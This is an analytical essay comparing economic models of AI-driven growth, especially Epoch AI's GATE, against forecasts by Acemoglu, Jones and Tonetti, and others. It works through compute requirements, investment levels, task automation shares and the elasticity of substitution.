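A single measure of effective compute also leaves out some physical constraints. The technical paper cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph showing that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. That limit applies to raw operations, so better algorithms might still get AI to full automation. But GATE treats better algorithms and more chips as equivalent, which would no longer be true near the limit.

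Running AI also costs money. GATE measures AI's contribution in digital workers, the number of people it would take to do the same amount of a task. It sets the computing power needed to run AI for the easiest task from early software that read printed characters, and for the hardest task from the human brain, with a margin added. The requirements for the tasks in between follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

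| Position of the task, from easiest to hardest | Computing per digital worker, FLOP a year | Hardware cost at GATE's starting prices |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the way up | 5 × 10^17 | $0.50 |
| Halfway | 3 × 10^19 | About $30 |
| Hardest | 10^24 | $1 million |

These costs assume that the AI has had enough training to do the task without extra reasoning. The hardest task initially costs far more than the $15,000 of hardware that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for a human brain, but research lowers the cost. At the lower end, digital workers cost almost nothing.

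### Why growth passes 20% so early

With GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do about 50% to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho expected explosive growth from the model, but not so soon. They conclude that essential human tasks hold back growth less than skeptics assume. Even when they made those tasks a much tighter constraint, growth usually still accelerated sharply.

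A simplified calculation shows where such high numbers come from. Suppose digital workers are unlimited in every task AI can do, people move freely to the remaining tasks, and the stock of ordinary capital stays fixed. With GATE's default values, output is then proportional to

1 / (1 − a)^1.65,

where a is the share of tasks AI can do. If people can't change tasks, the exponent falls to 1. Growth also depends on how quickly a rises. When effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, adding ten percentage points takes about 1.3 years.

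| AI's share of tasks rises from | Output gain if people can change tasks | Yearly growth | Output gain if they can't | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 21% | 16% | 13% | 9% |
| 30% to 40% | 29% | 21% | 17% | 12% |
| 50% to 60% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 18% |
| 70% to 80% | 95% | 66% | 50% | 36% |

The results are close to those Potlogea and Ho report, though this is partly luck, because in the full model capital grows and computing does not expand at a steady rate. The calculation does show that a fairly ordinary increase in computing, without an extraordinary investment boom, can produce growth above 20% if it automates tasks as quickly as GATE assumes. If full automation required twelve orders of magnitude more computing than the starting point instead of six, growth at 30% automation would be about 10% a year instead of 21%.

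Acemoglu estimates that automating 4.6% of tasks raises TFP by 0.66%. In the simplified version of GATE, adding the same 4.6 percentage points to AI's starting share raises output by about 9%. Acemoglu assumes moderate cost savings on each automated task, whereas in GATE the labor for that task becomes practically free and the people who used to do it can work elsewhere.

That difference depends on how much computing power easy tasks need, and GATE provides little evidence for its estimates. In GATE, a digital worker 30% of the way up the ranking needs about 1/60,000 of the computing power that the paper estimates for a human brain. This figure comes from interpolating between character recognition and the brain, and no measurement of actual jobs supports it. Even if it is right, firms would have to reorganize their work around AI before output rose.

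The supply of computing may be the smaller problem. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the data centers under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be enough work for the agents. A shortage of computing to run AI also rarely held back automation in Davidson's simulations.

### Three additions meant to slow growth

Potlogea and Ho thought GATE's default results were far too aggressive to be plausible, so they looked for missing factors that might moderate them. GATE has three optional additions for this purpose.

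One addition to the model is a gap between private and social returns to research. A company that discovers a better algorithm captures only part of the benefit, because competitors learn from it, so companies do less research than would be best for society. The addition makes the model's planner underestimate what research will achieve. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the planner treated each dollar of research spending as if it were only ten cents.

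Another addition is investor uncertainty. The planner no longer knows whether full automation is possible, and in the test gives even odds that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. This makes large early investments riskier. But once AI passes 30%, the planner knows for certain that full automation is coming. Real investors would get no such signal. They might still worry at 60% or 90% that AI could never do the remaining tasks, so the addition probably understates how long doubt would restrain investment.

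The last addition assumes that people can't change tasks. If AI takes over someone's task, that person can't help with the tasks that hold back output. This assumption is deliberately too pessimistic, since people do change jobs, but it gives a lower limit on what workers could contribute by moving. In the simplified calculation, it cuts yearly growth from 21% to 12% at 30% to 40% automation.

With all three obstacles included, GATE still predicts growth of 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and explosive growth around full automation. Potlogea and Ho take this as a sign that the acceleration is robust. They are reluctant to add more obstacles, because a modeler who keeps adding them until growth looks normal has chosen the result in advance.

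Their worry about choosing the answer is reasonable, but the test is narrower than it sounds. All three additions keep the same link between computing and tasks, and the same assumption that AI software alone can replace people at every task. The announcement of *GATE* acknowledges that in practice AI would often need robots or other equipment. None of the three additions directly limits the gains from physical tasks, as a model would if it required digital workers to have expensive equipment.

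### The $25 trillion puzzle

GATE's default planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The technical paper puts actual 2024 spending on AI computing at roughly $200 billion. OpenAI's Stargate project, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centers over several years, amounts to 2% of the planner's investment for 2025.

The planner invests so much because full automation would be very valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI able to do all their work could produce at least as much. Investing $25 trillion, or half a year of those earnings, can therefore be worthwhile even if it brings full automation forward only modestly.

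Much of the money would go toward the added cost of expanding quickly rather than toward more chips. GATE assumes that this cost rises steeply with the speed of expansion, because chip factories take about two years to build and need specialized equipment. When expansion is already very fast, buying twice as many new chips in a year costs about 16 times as much. The model's planner pays these prices because waiting would delay the gains from AI.

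Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why real investors behave differently. AI companies capture only part of the benefits, and they may expect regulation or special taxes on their profits. Nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work. Investors may also follow each other, or find it hard to take such an unfamiliar future seriously. Potlogea and Ho find none of these explanations fully satisfying. When they added the gap in research returns, investment in 2025 barely changed, perhaps because the gap applies to research and not to chips. Adding investor uncertainty as well lowered investment to about 15% of world output, which is still around $16 trillion.

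Potlogea and Ho see the remaining difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they add that AI's possible harms weigh against investing more. Skeptics can draw the opposite conclusion, because if investors with their own money at stake decline an apparently enormous profit, they may know something that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho accept that this is possible.

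The skeptics have the stronger argument about dates. GATE's growth of 23% in 2027 depends on an investment boom that would have had to start in 2025, on a scale that nobody attempted. The planner's choice is also a poor guide to what markets will do, because the planner cares about everyone's consumption, faces no competitors or voters, and knows the outcome. A private investor who gave full automation a 10% chance and stood to keep a tenth of the gains if it succeeded would expect, on average, only 1% of the total gains.

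The puzzle is weaker evidence against rapid growth at a given level of automation. The simplified calculation shows that growth could pass 20% even if computing increased much more slowly than the planner chooses. Whether growth would pass 20% depends on how many tasks each increase in computing lets AI take over, and actual investment in 2025 is little evidence of that number.

### Research that GATE leaves out

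AI researchers have also criticized GATE for being too conservative, partly because it doesn't allow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips or a larger economy. Potlogea and Ho say that GATE could produce such rapid software progress only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year.

The reason is the exponent of 0.14 in the research equation. With that exponent, doubling the money spent on software research makes progress only 10% faster. Making progress ten times as fast would take about 14 million times the money, even if ideas did not get harder to find.

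Evidence from Stockfish, a chess program, suggests an exponent of 0.4 for the work of human researchers. The technical paper multiplies this by 0.35 to get the 0.14, because spending more money doesn't bring in proportionally more researchers. This adjustment makes sense while people do the research, since talented programmers are scarce, but less sense once a company can buy more researchers by running more copies of an AI system. With an exponent of 0.4, making progress ten times as fast would take about 300 times the research effort, which is far easier to imagine than the increase needed at 0.14. GATE's default therefore keeps a human bottleneck in AI research even after AI can do every human task.

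The cost of AI has also been falling faster than GATE's starting values might suggest. GATE starts with the cost of effective compute falling by more than half each year, while Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Both figures can be right, because developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, which makes existing abilities much cheaper without letting AI do anything new. Effective compute doesn't distinguish this kind of progress from the kind that automates more tasks.

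The other complaint is that GATE holds general TFP constant. AI can do more work in the model, but it can't discover a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. Davidson's framework also leaves out AI's effect on research in general, although it includes ordinary productivity growth. The GATE team left out this effect partly because technology that improved with AI's help would often make output infinite at a finite date, and the planner's calculation can't handle infinite consumption. With TFP constant, growth in GATE levels off after full automation. According to the model's documentation in November 2026, Epoch AI still held TFP constant and planned to treat it more realistically in future versions.

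Potlogea and Ho argue that criticism from both directions is a reason for moderate confidence. They find it hard to justify putting the chance of 30% growth this century below 1% or above 99%. Almost any intermediate view falls within that range, including that of an economist who considers explosive growth unlikely.

The two sets of criticisms mostly apply to different periods, so they don't cancel out. Slow adoption, expensive robots and cautious investors would reduce growth while AI can still do only part of the work. General research by AI would matter most once human labor no longer limits production. Correcting GATE for both could lower its growth forecast for many years and raise it after that.

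## Whether the automated share of work is assumed or derived

In GATE, AI becomes able to do every task within about a decade, while Acemoglu expects it to take over about 5% of the economy's tasks in that time. Acemoglu assumed his share in advance, using ratings of what language models could do in 2023. GATE calculates its share from computing power, with a formula whose slope its builders had to guess. Neither number comes from observing AI at work across the economy.

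### The models on one scale

Jones and Tonetti have machines doing 81% of tasks in 2023 because they count every kind of machine, while GATE starts at 10% because it counts only what AI can do. Comparing these shares directly would be misleading. A fairer comparison is how much of the work people still do at the start of each forecast machines take over in ten years.

| Model | How it sets the share | Part of people's work taken over in ten years |
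|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Fixed, from ratings of current AI | 5% |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Assumed path | 10% |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Derived from research and fitted to past automation | 16% at the starting rate |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Same, but matched to the computer industry | 33% at the starting rate |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | Assumed path | About 50% |
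| *GATE* | Derived from effective compute | About 80% |
| Davidson (2023) | Derived from effective compute | All cognitive work, in about eight years |

The last two rows assume that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. GATE's ten years begin when AI starts taking over more tasks, and Davidson's eight years begin when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. The comparison is rough because Acemoglu weights tasks by wages, while Jones and Tonetti count each task equally. Jones and Tonetti also measure what machines actually do, while GATE and Davidson measure what AI could do.

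Even so, the table shows that Acemoglu's figure is low by historical standards. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 16% of the remaining human tasks in a typical decade since 1950. If AI takes over 5%, it will account for less than a third of a typical decade's automation. That is possible, since robots and conventional software will keep spreading too. The 16% also depends on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. If the true rate were 8%, AI's 5% would be more than half of a typical decade's automation.

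### What each method can predict

A fixed share works well for estimating what existing AI would be worth if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Readers can check each input, and the estimate doesn't depend on a theory of AI progress. But the ratings don't measure how quickly firms will adopt AI, so Acemoglu has to assume that adoption takes ten years. If it took five, the total gain would still be 0.66%, but the yearly gain would be twice as large.

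Assuming a fixed share also leaves out the possibility that AI will become able to do more tasks. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complains that most academic forecasts, such as Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's, assume that AI's capabilities won't grow. This is slightly unfair, because Aghion and Bunel do allow for falling computing costs, and Arnon lets the savings on each task grow for decades. But in all three forecasts, AI only gets cheaper or more useful at a fixed list of tasks.

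Korinek and Suh assume the path of automation in each scenario. This isolates the effect of automation on wages and output, but their model can't show which scenario is likely or when AGI will arrive. Automation in the model also doesn't slow down if investment falls sharply. The *GATE* paper describes its approach as similar, since in both models more computing lets machines do more complex tasks. In GATE, though, the growth of computing depends on how much the economy invests in it.

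In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate faster when research improves machines or when wages rise. The number of additional tasks that machines can do at a lower cost than people each year also depends on how much worse machines are at each successive task. Jones and Tonetti chose a formula for this decline with two adjustable numbers and fitted it to data from 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023.

Those data cover the rise in the automated share from 33% to 81%, but the forecast is about the remaining 19%, and history can't show whether machines will ever do the last of those tasks.

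Models based on effective compute can estimate when work will be automated and how those dates would change if chips became more expensive or investors lost interest. But the dates depend on uncertain training requirements. *GATE* infers even its starting share of automated work, using the value that makes spending on computing in the model match computing's actual share of GDP, rather than a count of tasks. An error elsewhere in the model, such as in the elasticity of substitution, would therefore make the starting share wrong too.

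For simplicity, the team assumed that the automated share of work rises steadily with each tenfold increase in effective compute, but the model would work with any other curve. The shape of the curve affects the dates, but growth can be uneven even when automation is steady. Erdil and Besiroglu simulated a case in which full automation raises output a hundredfold. The more essential each task was, the more of the growth came near the end, when machines took over the last human tasks. They conclude that slow automation can prevent explosive growth only if AI needs far more computing and data to automate everything than to start speeding up the economy.

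Deriving the share therefore replaces a guess about the share with a guess about the curve. This is an improvement in one respect, because the curve can be tested against evidence. If effective compute rose a thousandfold and AI could do hardly any more paid work than before, GATE would be wrong. No such result could refute Korinek and Suh's scenarios, because they only describe what would follow from a given path.

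### What wider coverage is worth

How much of the gap between the growth forecasts comes from the share itself? Suppose AI halved the cost of half of all tasks. Acemoglu's formula, which multiplies the affected share of GDP by the average cost saving, gives a productivity gain of 25%. Over ten years that is about 2.3% a year on top of the existing trend. Changing one input at a time separates the effect of coverage from the effect of larger savings:

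| Share of tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 4.6% | 50% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3% |

Wider coverage multiplies Acemoglu's result by about 11, and larger savings multiply it by about 3.5. Coverage therefore explains much of the gap between his forecast and the higher ones. An economy that grew 2.3 points faster than its 2% trend would double in about 16 years instead of 35, which would be a historic boom but far from explosive growth.

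The formula is unreliable for changes this large. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the exact calculation gives a gain of 37% instead of 25%, or 3.2% a year. Ordinary investment would also add to growth. If capital earns a third of income and grows in line with output, a 25% productivity gain eventually raises output by about 40%, or 3.4% a year if it all happens within the decade.

Even if AI did half of all tasks for free, and the workers who had done them moved to the other half, output could rise at most fourfold. Spread over a decade, that would be growth of 15% a year, after which growth would return to trend. A decade of 30% annual growth would require AI to do nearly three-quarters of all work at almost no cost. For growth to stay that high, the economy would have to reinvest its gains in machines that replace workers, or use AI to keep improving technology.

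### The case for letting AI improve

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extending current trends works for tasks AI already does passably, but not for tasks it can't do yet. Erdil expects most of the economic gains to come from the latter.

Earlier forecasters made this mistake. Frey and Osborne's influential 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over assumed that programmers would have to write rules for every contingency. Machine learning soon made that unnecessary. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions.

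Erdil thinks Acemoglu's estimate is reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but doesn't think AI in ten years will be that technology. The ratings may also rank tasks in the wrong order. The study Acemoglu used found that tasks requiring scientific skills were less exposed to language models. Erdil expects science to be relatively easy for AI in the long run, because evolution gave people highly efficient methods for seeing and moving but not for scientific reasoning.

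AI Frontiers traces the dispute between Acemoglu and Korinek to the same question. If AI gradually becomes able to do harder tasks, as Korinek assumes, a list of what it can do today is out of date as soon as a better model appears.

Erdil's alternative starts with the brain, which he estimates performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 by age 30. Developers already have that much computing power, and enough data for most tasks, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution took at most 10^45 operations to produce one. Developers have probably used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far, and Erdil expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030.

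If the amount they need is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^45, a thousandfold increase covers 3 of those 15, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning, and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He says the true chance should be higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computing power.

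This result depends almost entirely on treating every order of magnitude as equally likely, and there is little evidence for that. But the method can assign a probability to AI doing tasks it has never done, which a fixed list can't. It also doesn't require believing that advanced AI will arrive soon. Epoch AI points out that Erdil has publicly argued it is decades away.

Recent progress supports building in some improvement. In a survey organized by the AI Digest, 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, forecast the best scores on five tests for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results:

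| Test | Best score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |

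The forecasters expected large gains in a single year and were roughly right, except on Cybench, where they underestimated the gains. A forecast that held AI's abilities constant would have been wrong on every test. The gains in mathematics also fit Erdil's point about scientific reasoning. The best FrontierMath score had been only 2% shortly before the survey, until OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24%.

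Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the group's general index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024.

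This is evidence against a fixed share, but it also poses a problem for smooth curves. The acceleration roughly coincided with a new emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. A forecast that simply extended the growth of training compute would not have predicted when that change would come.

### Algorithms or computing power?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used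 more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

This would be a serious problem for a model based on raw computing power. Davidson and GATE use effective compute, which rises with better algorithms, so Kaplan's account doesn't contradict them. It does show that effective compute is hard to measure. Researchers can count chips, but they have to infer the quality of algorithms from how well models perform. Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Anyone who relied on them would have attributed some of the gains from algorithms to chips, and would then overestimate how much a shortage of chips would slow AI.

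Kaplan's figure also allows a rough check of Davidson's thresholds. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that training AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms. A model trained with 10^26 operations could be that capable if algorithms had become a million times as efficient, which means improving tenfold every year from 2020 to 2026. If algorithms improved more slowly, either such models can't yet do 20% of cognitive tasks or the threshold was too high. To find out which, someone would have to measure how much cognitive work AI can do, and neither Davidson's model nor GATE includes such a measurement.

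Effective compute may not be a single quantity. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In an invented example, a technique saves 10% in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Multiplying computing power by one number for software efficiency then gives the wrong answer at some scales. The *GATE* paper lists this problem among its limitations, along with leaving out the supply of training data. Davidson thinks the problem has little effect on the case for rapid progress in software if AI companies remeasure their algorithms every few months, as he guesses they do. He asks the companies to publish the data.

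### From test scores to paid work

The weakest part of the case for compute-based models is the step from a more capable AI to a larger share of paid work. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has evenly spaced units. A rise from 20% to 30% on a test may take much more or much less improvement than a rise from 80% to 90%. So when an index rises twice as fast, AI isn't necessarily improving twice as fast. The share of work AI can do, weighted by wages, would be a better scale for economists, because a dollar of wages is worth the same at either end of the scale. But the compute-based models estimate that share from a curve and don't track it from one AI model to the next.

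Tests also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench has tidy problems with clear feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. So an AI that outscores human experts on RE-Bench may still be unable to do their job. AI Frontiers notes that AI has passed the US medical licensing and bar exams but still struggles to fold laundry.

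Software development at Anthropic gives some idea of the difference between speeding up one task and speeding up the whole job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Yet METR estimates that Anthropic was developing its AI systems only about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

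The eightfold and twofold figures have different baselines, and more code isn't always more useful work, so the ratio between them means little. But a forecaster who treated the eightfold increase in code as the gain in output would probably be far off. The twofold estimate is also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

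Revenue is closer to economic value than test scores are, and the enthusiasts underestimated it. The median forecaster in the 2025 survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. They were earning $30.4 billion, nearly five times as much as a year before. Epoch AI attributes part of the error to an outdated starting figure in the survey, but finds that revenue also grew much faster than people expected.

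Still, $30.4 billion is only about 0.06% of the $50 trillion the world's workers earn. If revenue kept growing at the same rate, it would exceed all those wages within five years. That would require nearly full automation, so the trend is poor evidence that full automation is coming. Spending on training runs can't outgrow the economy forever either. A model that builds in these trends also has to specify when they slow down.

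Adoption data don't settle the matter. In May 2026, AI Frontiers cited Census Bureau data showing that fewer than 10% of businesses in most sectors used AI. Baslandze and colleagues found a higher share, but they counted firms that had invested in AI, which a firm can do without changing much of its work. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) finds that the lack of a visible effect on the whole economy fits two explanations: AI may be useful for only a small part of GDP, or firms may still be reorganizing around it.

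Acemoglu's forecast fits either explanation, since it predicts a small gain over ten years. Low adoption is evidence against the immediate adoption that GATE and Davidson's model assume. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI could already do 5% or 20% of people's work.

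## How far the remaining human tasks hold back output

Two forecasters can agree about how much work machines will take over and still disagree about how much output will rise. If machines did a third of the economy's work for free, output would rise by 19% or by 180%, depending on how much the forecaster assumes the work left to people holds back everything else.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones brought Baumol's argument into models of AI. They suggested that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve." In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. People's share of tasks shrinks toward zero, but growth settles at only 2% a year and labor keeps about two-thirds of income. The Baumol effect limits spending on machine-made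 goods to about a third of the total.

### When some tasks become free

Jones and Tonetti work out the extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Call the output of those tasks B and the output of all other tasks A, each in units that already include its weight. Total output Y then follows

Y^(−r) = A^(−r) + B^(−r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ.

In a competitive economy, B's share of total costs, s, equals B^(−r) divided by Y^(−r). A^(−r) is therefore (1 − s) × Y^(−r). When B becomes infinite, B^(−r) falls to zero and total output rises to A. This gives

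new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The formula needs only a cost share, which is much easier to observe than a share of tasks.

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by about 2%. At the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is 0.9%. Even at 0.75, it is only 6%.

Their larger example is cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labor earns about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this, or about a third of GDP, pays for cognitive tasks. Infinite output of those tasks would raise GDP by 19% if σ is 0.3.

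Jones's essay also finds a 19% gain, but from a bigger change. According to Conversable Economist, AI replaces half of all inputs in that calculation. For half the economy, the formula gives a gain of 19% if σ is 0.2, the value Bayesian Investor attributes to Jones's model, and 35% if σ is 0.3.

Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. The effects are modest only if σ is very low. If the links have equal cost shares, output rises by 61% at a σ of 0.2, more than doubles at 0.3 and grows nearly sevenfold at 0.5.

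### Why GATE gets a bigger gain

GATE's default value for (σ − 1)/σ is −0.65, so σ is about 0.61. The exponent in the formula is then 1.54 instead of 0.43, and making a third of the economy free raises output by 87%.

The exponent grows very quickly as σ approaches 1, so a small disagreement about σ becomes a large one about output:

| σ | Gain when a third of the economy becomes free | Where the value comes from |
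|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 8% | Lowest setting in GATE |
| 0.3 | 19% | Jones and Tonetti |
| 0.5 | 50% | Korinek and Suh |
| 0.61 | 87% | GATE default |
| 0.75 | 238% | High case in Jones and Tonetti's illustration |
| 0.83 | 659% | Highest setting in GATE |

The comparison is loose because the two models define tasks differently. Jones and Tonetti's tasks cover the whole economy, including work that machines already do. In *GATE*, σ applies only to labor tasks, and labor as a whole then combines with ordinary capital at an elasticity of 1. A third of GDP is about half of what labor earns, so the equivalent event in GATE is half of all labor tasks becoming free. Under GATE's full production function, this doubles output if capital is fixed and nobody changes jobs.

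### Where the displaced workers go

The analysis so far has assumed that people whose tasks are automated contribute nothing afterward. Output changes a lot if they move to the remaining tasks instead, and a simple model economy with workers and no machines shows by how much.

Say 90 people divide their time evenly among many equally important tasks. Machines then take over a third of the tasks for free, and the 30 people who did them join the other 60. Every remaining task now has one and a half times as many workers. That multiplies output by 1.5 on top of the earlier gain, whatever σ is. In general, moving workers adds a factor of 1/(1 − s), so the formula becomes

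new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)).

The gain is now 78% with Jones and Tonetti's value of σ and 180% with GATE's. Even if σ were zero, so that tasks could not replace each other at all, output would rise by 50%, because 50% more people would be doing the work that limits it.

These numbers are illustrations, not results from either model. Leaving machines out exaggerates the benefit, because the tasks that existing machines do can also become weak links. The last row of this table allows for that, and assumes that cognitive labor, other labor and capital each start with a third of income, that cognitive work becomes free, and that the stock of capital doesn't change.

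| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers contribute nothing | 19% | 50% | 87% |
| They move, in an economy with labor only | 78% | 125% | 180% |
| They move, in an economy that also uses capital | 48% | 100% | 154% |

Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers concentrate on the remaining tasks. Only the warm-up calculation leaves this out, so its 19% figure understates their own view of how much free cognitive work would raise output. A figure closer to 48% would be fairer, and it would rise further as the economy built more machines.

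The gain in output also depends on how many displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. By default, everyone in GATE can switch at once, which the *GATE* paper says may make its estimates relatively aggressive. In the alternative setting, nobody can switch. In the labor-only economy, if half of the displaced workers found equally productive work, the gain would be 49% at a σ of 0.3 and 133% at a σ of 0.61.

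The model by Korinek and colleagues falls in the middle, because people who lose cognitive work have to search for jobs in other occupations. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, but GDP growth still reaches 15% a year. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper, believes in weak links, so an economist can hold that view and still predict fast growth if automation comes fast enough.

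The effect on annual growth depends on both the size of the gain and how long it takes to arrive. If cognitive work became free over ten years, a 19% gain would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, a 48% gain 4 points and a 180% gain nearly 11. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they suggest growth of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Over a decade, that would leave output roughly 21% to 34% above a 2% trend. By this arithmetic, their baseline fits an economy in which AI makes cognitive work almost free but σ is low and many displaced workers are slow to find equally useful jobs, or one with a higher σ and less automation.

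### Measuring σ

Both models are based on research into how easily capital substitutes for labor, a related question, rather than on direct estimates of how easily one task substitutes for another. Economists usually estimate capital-labor substitution from how firms respond to prices. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

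Jones and Tonetti cite three studies of the elasticity. Gechert and colleagues (2022) collected estimates from more than a hundred papers. The raw average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and weaknesses in the methods. Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimated 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing since about 1970 by adding up the responses of individual plants, including shifts of business between plants. Young (2025) used data on US industries and found 0.4 to 0.5. GATE's default comes from a fourth study, by Knoblach and colleagues (2019), who estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole economy.

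The two ends of that last range lead to very different forecasts. If a third of the economy became free and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by 39% at a value of 0.45 but become 15 times as large at 0.87. The GATE paper converts both ends to its own parameter and uses roughly the midpoint.

Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper limit on σ. When labor becomes expensive, a firm can use more of the tasks that machines already do and also automate more tasks. The measured elasticity between capital and labor includes both responses, while σ covers only the first. This is a good reason to choose a σ below most of the estimates, and it counts against using GATE's default in a model like theirs.

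It counts less against GATE itself, where σ describes substitution among kinds of labor, such as drafting contracts and caring for patients. None of the four studies measures this substitution. GATE's value for σ is therefore mostly a guess, though not obviously too high or too low.

History provides indirect evidence that σ is below 1. Aghion and colleagues point out that if σ were 1, long-run growth would equal the rate of technological progress divided by labor's share of income. With progress of 1% a year, growth would be 1.5% when machines did a third of the work and 2% when they did half. Automation should then have raised both growth and capital's share of income throughout the twentieth century, but both were fairly stable. Perhaps, though, they were stable because people invented new tasks as quickly as machines took over old ones, in which case σ could be higher.

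Estimates from the past may also fail to describe AI. Coey doubts that even the "deep" parameters of such models will stay the same as AI advances. That doubt extends to σ, and two papers from 2026 suggest how σ could change.

*AI and Scale* (2026) models the cost of training an AI system for a task separately from the cost of running it. Training is a fixed cost, so automation becomes profitable first at firms that do a lot of the same work. Using figures for computer vision, the paper projects that 23% of firms, which employ 60% of workers, will have automated by 2035. The elasticity of substitution between labor and AI starts above 1 and ends below 1, so labor's share of income first falls and then recovers. An economist who measured the elasticity early would conclude that AI replaces people easily and would miss that human labor later limits output.

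In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues question whether the list of tasks stays fixed. In their theory, production is a sequence of steps, and AI can run several neighboring steps as a chain. Firms decide how to group steps into tasks and jobs. Handing work to a person in the middle of a chain and back is costly, so a firm might give AI a step that a person does better. Productivity then responds unevenly to better AI. Improvements may do little until one joins two chains and removes several human steps at once. Estimates of σ based on how firms organized work before AI wouldn't predict that jump.

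The best-supported value for a model of the whole economy is probably between 0.3 and 0.6. In that range, partial automation can't produce infinite output, but the gain from free cognitive work could be anywhere from about 50% to 150% if displaced workers can move.

### A hundred million times the computing power

Supporters of the low values often point to computers. As Jones notes, a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. US growth stayed at about 2% a year despite so much progress in one input, so these supporters question why AI would raise it.

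One reply is that computers took over calculation and record-keeping, while people kept doing nearly everything else. *GATE* treats AI as different from earlier automation because AI could eventually do every labor task.

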